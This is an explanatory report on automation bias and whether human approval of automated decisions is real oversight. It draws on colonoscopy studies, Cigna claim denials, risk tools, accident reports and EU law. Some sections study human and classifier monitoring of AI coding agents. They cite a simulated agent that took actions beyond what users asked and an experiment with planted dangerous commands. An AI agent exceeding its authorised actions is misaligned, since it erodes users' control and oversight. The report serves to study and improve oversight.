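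A Norwegian trial found no such loss after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
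|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for patient differences, neither group performed significantly better or worse after AI than before it. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval rules out a relative loss as large as the main Polish estimate but still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also measured different things, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of skill or attention may therefore be temporary.

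Inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI but showed no lasting gain in the adjusted figures. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than conventionally trained ones. Their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so individual differences could easily explain the result.

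The way people use an aid may also affect what they can do without it. *Borrowed or kept?* (2026) tested people's reasoning 20 minutes after a single writing session. Participants told to adopt an AI's text reasoned worse without AI than people who had never used it, but those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did not. Asking people for their own answer first may therefore help preserve their skills as well as make overreliance easier to measure.

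### How long the effects last

The experiments on training tested people within hours:

| Study | What people experienced | When researchers tested the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Explanation of automation bias | Same session, straight after training |
| Bahner and colleagues | Practice with missed alarms | Same session, during the next 100 minutes |
| Bahner, Hüper and Manzey | Practice with wrong diagnoses | In the test phase that followed practice |
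| Manzey and colleagues | One wrong diagnosis at the start | Same session, after 30 minutes or two hours of work |
| *Borrowed or kept?* | One writing session with AI | 20 minutes later |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Routine use of AI on some days | Over about three months, with AI still in use |
| Pedersen and colleagues | A period with AI, then its removal | Over several months after removal |

None of the four training experiments in the table tested people again after weeks or months. The two colonoscopy studies lasted longer, but they measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its errors. An employer who pays for training should therefore repeat the seeded-error test after one month and after six, using new errors so that people can't rely on memory.

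To check whether staff are losing skill, an employer can have them do a random sample of cases without the aid every month. The employer should record the time spent on each case and, if possible, compare the results with those of a team that hasn't yet started using the aid. If both teams get worse when the workload rises, the aid is probably not the main cause of the decline.

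## How to tell whether human approval is a formality

Five tests help distinguish real review from rubber-stamping: time per decision, override rate, catch rate on deliberately planted errors, access to independent information, and power to refuse without penalty. The first two are sensible starting points because they usually need only existing records, but only the third directly measures the share of errors reviewers catch.

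### Time per decision

If reviewers spend less time on a case than it takes to open and read the file, they can't have examined it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that this was happening at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's software flagged claims for tests or treatments that were not on the company's list for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have left her about ten seconds for each even if she had worked full time on nothing else.

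Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't prevent anyone from getting care. But the former executive who developed the system told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

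On that account, the process never showed the doctors the patient's records, so they could not have neglected the records in favour of the software's answer. Automation bias is therefore the wrong explanation, and training the doctors to be more sceptical would have changed nothing.

A long review time is much weaker evidence about the quality of a review than a short one. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but the reviewers wrote fewer comments on the code. The proposals probably just waited longer in a queue. A useful log has to record how long the reviewer had the file open.

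### Override rate

The override rate limits how many of an aid's errors reviewers can have corrected:

*share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ aid's error rate*

Suppose an aid is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases (5%) and reviewers override 50 of its outputs (0.5%). The reviewers caught at most 10% of the errors, and only 5% if half their overrides were mistaken.

The same 50 overrides mean something quite different with a better aid:

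| Aid's error rate | Errors in 10,000 cases | Most that 50 overrides can have caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.5% |
| 5% | 500 | 10% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100%, with at least 40 needless overrides |

A low override rate does not show whether human approval is a formality when the aid is nearly always right. Someone has to estimate the aid's error rate separately, for example by having people decide a random sample of cases without seeing the aid's output.

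In 2014 Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could override the result, but early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. If the software put 10% of people in the wrong group, the clerks corrected less than a tenth of its errors.

That error rate is only an assumption, but other evidence suggests that many of the approvals were a formality. Clerks mostly lacked time to consider the decisions in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They probably did not accept the results out of trust, since 44% of job centres told a government evaluation that the profiling was useless in their daily work. In some offices clerks effectively left the decision to the computer, while in others they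 treated its result as one part of a broader assessment, so a national override rate can obscure the offices where clerks really check the results. The government decided to abolish the system by December 2019, after criticism and a ruling by the Constitutional Court. The court objected that parliament had not set out in law which data the software could use, not that clerks approved its results too readily.

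Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. An official told AlgorithmWatch that the staff who validate its results agree with them in at least 95% of cases (*In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). According to a 2014 report, the tool rated 77% of prisoners who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not as low risk. At least 23% of its ratings were therefore wrong. If staff changed 5% of the ratings, they could have corrected at most 22% of those errors.

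This doesn't show that the staff were careless. Nobody can foresee every new offence, and the tool has changed since 2014. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied RisCanvi, found it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient, so staff might often agree with it after examining a case properly. The official said in defence that the result guides decisions without determining them. The prisons could test that by having staff rate some prisoners before seeing the tool's result.

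Spanish police use another tool, VioGén, to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer more of it. Officers can overrule its score but accept it about 95% of the time, officials said in a New York Times report republished by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In a judicial review of 98 killings of women the tool had assessed, it had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Low scores can therefore be disastrously wrong, but the review covered only women who died, so it does not give the tool's error rate. It also does not show how many of the scores a more careful officer would have raised.

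In a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Spain's Interior Ministry responded to criticism by saying that the score supports an assessment by a police expert who also considers other factors. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told ABC News that experienced officers tend to trust the tool and that it reduces the bias in their own judgement. Either claim could be true, but Eticas says in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that it has offered the ministry a free confidential audit several times since 2018 and the ministry took no action. The government announced a significant update of the tool in January 2025.

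### Catch rate on seeded errors

Deliberately seeded errors can test whether people catch an aid's mistakes, even when no one knows how often the aid is wrong. The largest recent test of this kind involved Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and asks permission before it runs commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid professional testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it.

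Anthropic was comparing people with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks the commands instead. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands and missed 116. The testers had refused only six of the 116, and most of the commands they did refuse were ones the classifier also blocked. Adding human approval as a second check after the classifier would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

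Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had none of their own code to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. The article also does not report how many safe commands the classifier wrongly blocked in this experiment. But the result shows that displaying an obvious danger, with a button to refuse it, is not enough to make most people stop.

Asking reviewers whether they still check properly cannot replace such a test. In interviews and other work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe lapses in their oversight of AI agents but might not recognise them at the time.

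### Independent information and the power to refuse

Listing everything reviewers see and crossing out whatever the aid produced shows whether they have independent information. If nothing left could contradict the aid, the approval is a formality however long it takes. Cigna's doctors would have failed this test. So would someone who approves a command that runs a script without seeing the script, an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). The approval request shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files.

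A second reviewer does not help if both reviewers rely on the same score. More than 200 Spanish court rulings in 2024 cited a formula that prisons use to decide on temporary releases, according to Civio's *Spanish prisons use a 30-year-old algorithm to decide on temporary releases* (2025). The formula classifies foreign prisoners without ties as high risk even if they have no other risk factors. A judge who relies on the score to review a prison's decision will repeat any mistake in the score.

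The power to refuse is harder to judge from a written procedure, which will usually say that staff may override the aid. A better test is to check, for the last 20 refusals, who else had to approve them, how much extra work they caused, whether they stood, and what happened to the people who made them. Polish clerks were formally allowed to refuse but were afraid to. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared cases, on which a doctor who never opened a file would score well.

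### How repeated requests turn into habit

A person supervising an AI agent can face hundreds of approval requests a day. Nearly all are harmless, so approving one without reading it seldom has bad consequences and lets the work continue. Reading it takes time and usually doesn't change the decision. After enough requests, people may approve by habit, which researchers call approval fatigue.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about how they handle approval requests. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Saving attention for riskier requests is sensible, as long as people can tell which ones they are.

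A high approval rate alone doesn't show that people approve requests by reflex. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. But if 1% of the commands were dangerous, users who refused 3% could have caught them all. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, but they may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

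The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of habit. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may occur because people who approve quickly get through more requests, so they make up a larger share of the testers who reach 50.

Experienced users also change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic suggests that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. This may well be better supervision than approving every step, but the interruption rate doesn't prove it, because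 17% of interruptions happened when the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also can't prevent damage that a command has already done, such as deleting files.

People who review code carefully can still approve a coding agent's actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can expose a password and leave no trace in the finished code, so an organisation has to test the approval of actions separately from code review.

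Reducing the number of approval requests did not improve oversight in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent, which took seven actions beyond what they had asked for. People who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of these. Others first set rules for when the agent could act, must ask or must never act. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18 but let through about 60% of the extra actions, mostly because they chose "ask" and then approved the action. Some may have been happy with the extra actions, so not every approval was necessarily an error.

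Outside experiments, fatigue is hard to distinguish from well-founded trust. Yu and colleagues found that between reviewers' first and last tenth of reviews, the approval rate for AI code rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months. The reviewers may have grown careless with AI code, or the code may have improved and needed fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of its quality, but planting known errors in the code and checking whether reviewers catch them could show which explanation is right.

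### When fatigue makes people dismiss the machine

Fatigue makes doctors more likely to override drug-safety alerts. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that clinicians became less likely to accept alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones.

Fatigue pushes people towards whichever answer lets them get on with the job, so a tired developer approves the request and a tired doctor dismisses the alert. Human review can therefore be a formality whether the override rate is high or low.

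The bound also applies when doctors accept few alerts. If half of the alerts are right and doctors accept 10% of all alerts, they act on at most a fifth of the right ones. If only 5% are right, accepting 10% could be enough to act on all of the right ones, and the hospital's main problem is the 95% of alerts that should not have appeared.

### Reviewers who do depart from the aid

Judges often disagree with the risk scores they receive. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study in which judges followed a bail tool's recommendations 70% of the time. The judges weren't rubber-stamping, but this rate doesn't show that they caught the tool's errors. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant information that it lacked. Weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address,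 which is a poor predictor of whether someone will reoffend or miss court.

Overrides can also introduce bias. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) recounts that judges in Kentucky rejected recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, by contrast, judges who departed from a tool spared young people some of the longer sentences it would have led to. An organisation therefore needs to know how often people override a tool, in which cases, and whether they were right.

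In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) found that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whatever its source. Civil servants in the last experiment did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made them more alert to such bias.

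A newer experiment did find special deference to AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave Greek teachers a pupil's work with a suggested mark of five, and told them the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The work deserved either eight or two. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that when the mark was too harsh, teachers were significantly less likely to correct it if they thought it came from AI, even though they knew the subject and had the pupil's answers in front of them.

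### Whether approval can make matters worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argued that the policies can therefore do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the person who makes the final decision instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. That person may also take the blame for the algorithm's errors.

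RisCanvi illustrates the second step. AlgorithmWatch reports that prisoners would find it very hard to appeal against its result, because judges regard the prison administration as the real decision-maker. Staff approval therefore makes the score harder to challenge, even though staff nearly always agree with it. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting the algorithm.

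People can correct these systems when they have the evidence and the independence they need. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. If human review had been abolished because the first two doctors added nothing, the outside doctor's review would have been lost too. But the correction came seven months after the test, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a good appeal procedure can't make up for a poor first decision.

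This reply is compatible with Green's demand for evidence. An agency could keep its reviewers but rely on them only as far as tests with seeded errors show that they catch mistakes. If the reviewers did no better than the Claude Code testers, the agency would have to plan for them to miss about 86 of every 100 errors.

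## How to judge whether automation bias caused an accident

After an accident, it is often easy to show that someone trusted a machine that was wrong. To show that automation bias caused the accident, an investigator has to establish four things:

1. The aid gave wrong output or failed to flag a problem.
2. Correct information was available from a source that did not depend on the aid.
3. The person had the time and authority to act on that information.
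4. Someone without the aid would probably have done better.

A person without independent information just received bad information, and a person without time or authority had no chance to use what they knew. The fourth condition matters because people also make mistakes without automation. A driver looking at a phone, for example, may crash in any car. This condition is also the hardest to establish, since nobody can rerun the accident. The best evidence comes from people who faced the same situation without the aid, either at the time or later in a simulator.

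### Hindsight and circular explanations

An investigator who knows that a ship ran aground can list every sign that it was off course. The officer on watch saw those signs one at a time, among many others that meant nothing. To allow for this, the investigator can record when each sign appeared, what else might have explained it and how often it had appeared before without trouble. The investigator can also show the record up to a given sign to qualified people who don't know how the voyage ended, and ask what they would do next.

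Calling an operator complacent adds little, as Dekker and Hollnagel argued. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), illustrates the problem. It describes automation complacency as a drop in performance that results from inadequate monitoring, and calls the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". On that definition, blaming complacency only repeats that she wasn't watching. The report's findings about why it was so easy for her not to watch are more useful. For example, supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators at work.

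The official reports on six accidents support the following judgements:

| Accident | Aid wrong or silent | Independent information | Time to use it | Better without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Hours | Very likely |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Very little | About a minute | Unclear |
| Asiana 214, 2013 | Not controlling speed | Yes | Probably enough | Unclear |
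| Uber test car, 2018 | Yes | Yes | 2 to 4 seconds | Likely |
| Ford in San Antonio, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Up to 12 seconds | Likely |
| Ford in Philadelphia, 2024 | Yes | Yes | About 5 seconds or less | Doubtful |

### The Royal Majesty

On June 9, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) concludes that the ship's GPS antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes later. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading, and the autopilot followed those estimates without correcting for wind or current. The next evening the ship ran aground near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

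The officers had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio signals from land and showed the correct position after the grounding. They also plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots were bound to agree with the map on the screen. The autopilot's position alarm was not an independent check either, because it compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, and after the fault both came from the same speed and heading data.

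The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then, so his account is hard to believe. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

In the last two hours, lookouts reported red lights that ships on the planned route don't normally see, and the second officer did nothing. He later told the master he had seen an expected buoy, although he had not. When a lookout then reported blue and white water ahead, he again did nothing. He said afterwards that perhaps the radar had not reflected the buoy. That could explain one missing buoy but not the lights, and he could have checked the Loran-C in moments.

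This is the clearest case of the six. Without the GPS map, the officers would have had to rely on the Loran-C and on what they could see, and both would have shown them the error. But overreliance was only part of the probable cause, which also included poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act. The receiver had signalled its fault with a one-second chirp and small letters on a screen in a room behind the main console, and the installer had not connected a louder alarm. The crew had also left the depth alarm set to zero. At the usual three metres, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

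The autopilot's manufacturer later changed its software and took steps to exclude receivers that could switch to dead reckoning from its systems. The NTSB recommended that ships' navigation systems compare independent receivers, and that critical alarms sound until someone silences them.

### The Patriot battery

In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, apparently heading straight for the battery.

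According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about a minute to decide and little independent information. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for a second such signal, and the communications equipment that would have given it a wider view of the airspace was still on its way from the United States.

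Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. But the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A crew without the computer's classification might have held fire, or might have been no better able to identify the aircraft.

CSET uses the Patriot as an example of an error of commission. The British findings fit that description poorly, because the crew had little evidence to contradict the computer. If they were biased towards trusting it, the Army had taught them that bias. The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including overly broad classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training and the planning of flight routes.

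A Patriot also shot down a US Navy F-18, killing its pilot. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called for changes to software, displays and training to give operators more control. British commanders recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of failure in the Tornado's identification equipment.

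### Asiana Flight 214

In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall, killing three people. GBH's *NTSB* (2014) reports that the acting chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems that they did not fully understand". But the board did not mention overreliance in its four probable causes, which were the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a delayed decision to abandon the landing.

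The airspeed was available to the crew throughout, so the second condition was met. The fourth is doubtful, because the pilot might also have struggled in an aircraft without automatic speed control. NTSB slides describe him as experienced but lacking critical flying skills, and stressed about landing without the usual electronic guidance to the correct descent path. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible. The instructor beside the pilot stepped in too late.

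The pilot of Asiana Flight 214 may also have misunderstood what the automation was doing, which is different from trusting it too much. A pilot who wrongly thinks the speed control is on needs a clearer display or better training, and a general warning about overreliance would not correct that mistake. The system's complexity and inadequate documentation contributed to the crash. ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* lists recommendations for more manual flying, an alert for low speed and height, and a review of the 777's automatic flight controls.

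### The Uber test car and Tesla's Autopilot

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had programmed the software to delay emergency braking for a second and relied on the operator to take over.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. That satisfies the third condition, but it doesn't show how this operator would have behaved in an ordinary car. Better evidence for the fourth condition comes from earlier in the trip, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Hardly anyone could do that while steering, so the automation at least made a distraction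 of that length possible.

The operator had also broken Uber's rule against using phones, which an investigator could treat as misconduct rather than bias. But Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months earlier and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which might have prevented the crash. The pedestrian had taken methamphetamine and was crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later restored the second operator and the Volvo's braking system, and installed cameras that alert operators and their supervisors when an operator looks away for several seconds.

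The NTSB also cited driver inattention and overreliance in two crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, also examined the design. According to CSET, it found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role, and concluded that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. These findings are compatible because a system's design can make it easy for drivers to rely on it too much. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add alerts and controls, and four months later NHTSA opened an investigation that covered the update.

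### Two crashes with hands-free driving

The most recent of these official inquiries is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, hit stationary cars at over 70 mph. It cites overreliance, which it notes is sometimes called automation bias, in the probable cause of each crash.

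In San Antonio, the driver had a clear view of the stopped car for about 12 seconds. He was looking at the navigation screen and watched the road for only about one of the last five seconds before the crash. The car had warned him twice in the last 30 seconds about looking away. A driver ahead of him had avoided the same stopped car by changing lanes. She is the closest comparison, but people also look at navigation screens while steering themselves, so automation may not explain his inattention.

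The NTSB inferred overreliance partly from evidence that the driver understood the system and its limits. But above 65 mph, the car's cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, and the owner's manual didn't say so. The driver may have known he had to watch the road without knowing about this limit.

The evidence for overreliance is much weaker in the Philadelphia crash. The Ford driver's estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, she was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and she was probably using her phone. A drunk driver could easily have crashed at that speed without automation. Just before the crash, another driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. NTSB could not interview the Ford driver, and it inferred overreliance from an earlier distraction alert and from how she seemed to be holding the phone.

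The car's monitoring system recorded that she was looking ahead for the last five seconds, but a camera image showed what looked like a phone in her hand. A record of where someone was looking is therefore not enough to show what they were paying attention to.

The NTSB recommended that Ford detect when drivers are repeatedly distracted for short periods, and distinguish drivers looking at the road from drivers looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road. It also recommended that Ford prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off.

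### Wrongful accusations

CSET attributes the British Post Office scandal partly to automation bias. Faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. CSET says there was substantial evidence that the software was wrong. But a researcher it quotes calls the affair "a scandal about the gross failure of management". An investigator choosing between these explanations would need to know who had seen the evidence, because managers who knew about the faults and prosecuted anyway were not deferring to the software.

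The same test applies when police arrest the wrong person after a face-recognition match. A witness who picks the suspect out of a photo line-up is a poor check on the match, because the software selects people who resemble the culprit and the same resemblance may fool the witness. If the police could have checked an alibi or phone record but didn't, that is much better evidence that they relied too much on the software. The investigator should also ask whether the same officers would have made the arrest on an equally weak tip from a person.

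### What accident records can say about frequency

Accident reports can show how overreliance happens and which designs make it easier, but not how often it happens. There is usually no accident to investigate when someone catches an aid's error or relies on an aid that turns out to be right.

The Patriot's rate of mistaken firings depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and two firings at friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so there was about one mistaken firing for every 20,000 sorties. Neither figure measures overreliance. To measure it, an investigator would need to know how often the system misidentified a friendly aircraft when the crew had good reason to doubt it, and in how many of those cases the crew held fire.

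The NTSB found that car manufacturers differed in how many crashes with partial automation they reported and where they got their information, so federal crash counts are probably incomplete. A manufacturer that is better at detecting its cars' crashes could therefore appear to have a more dangerous system.

A company can learn more by sampling ordinary use. Uber already had cameras pointed at its operators, and before anyone died it could have reviewed a random selection of trips to see how often they looked at their phones.

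## What the law requires of human oversight

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require the makers of some AI systems to help users stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no other EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Until the duty takes effect, European organisations have to look mainly to data protection law, which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. This raises the question of when a person's approval is enough to mean that the computer did not decide alone.

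### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, or built into medical devices. The official text, as amended in July 2026 and published in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs:

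1. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds them into the system, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both.
4. The provider must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.
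5. Before a deployer acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it.

Many studies have found people approving outputs without reading them, so doing this is arguably a foreseeable misuse under paragraph 2. A provider that designs for a perfectly attentive reviewer may therefore not meet the requirement.

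Paragraph 4 describes automation bias as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". This description fits errors of commission better than errors of omission, because an aid that misses a problem may produce no output to rely on. The separate duty to help overseers detect malfunctions may cover errors of omission.

The two-person check is the most concrete rule in Article 14, but its value depends on how often the two people make the same mistakes. If each of them confirms 30% of the system's false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm 9%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will confirm the same 30%, and the second person will add nothing. Some overlap is likely, because the software picks out people who look alike. EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities,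 even though a false match there can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must report it and suspend its use. They must usually tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

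Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias or how much time a reviewer needs. The "necessary support" it requires could reasonably include time, since even a trained reviewer with full authority can't check a file in 1.2 seconds.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months may be too short to investigate errors that surface late, such as Cigna's refusal to pay for a blood test, which took seven months to correct. The logs may also record what the system did but not what the reviewer opened.

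### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Providers and deployers must already take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI systems, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. National authorities gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, but enforcement can begin only in member states that have set up their authority.

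Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

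The standard on human oversight is one of those still unfinished. A draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment in Germany until October 7. It has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Each clause starts on the same page as the topic after it, so neither can be long. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so deployers may find little in it about how to test their own staff.

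### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

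In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case is known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained its method only in broad terms and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

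The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

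The judgment does not define "strongly" numerically, and an overall override rate may not show how strongly a bank relies on a score. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 98 of the low scorers, and also refuses 200 of the 900 applicants with good scores for other reasons. It departs from the score in 202 cases, or about 20%, which looks like independent judgement. But a low score still leads to refusal 98% of the time, which is the pattern that mattered in the SCHUFA case.

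The result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Another lender could try to show that it would have refused its low-scoring applicants anyway. The best evidence would be a sample of applications that its staff decided without seeing the score.

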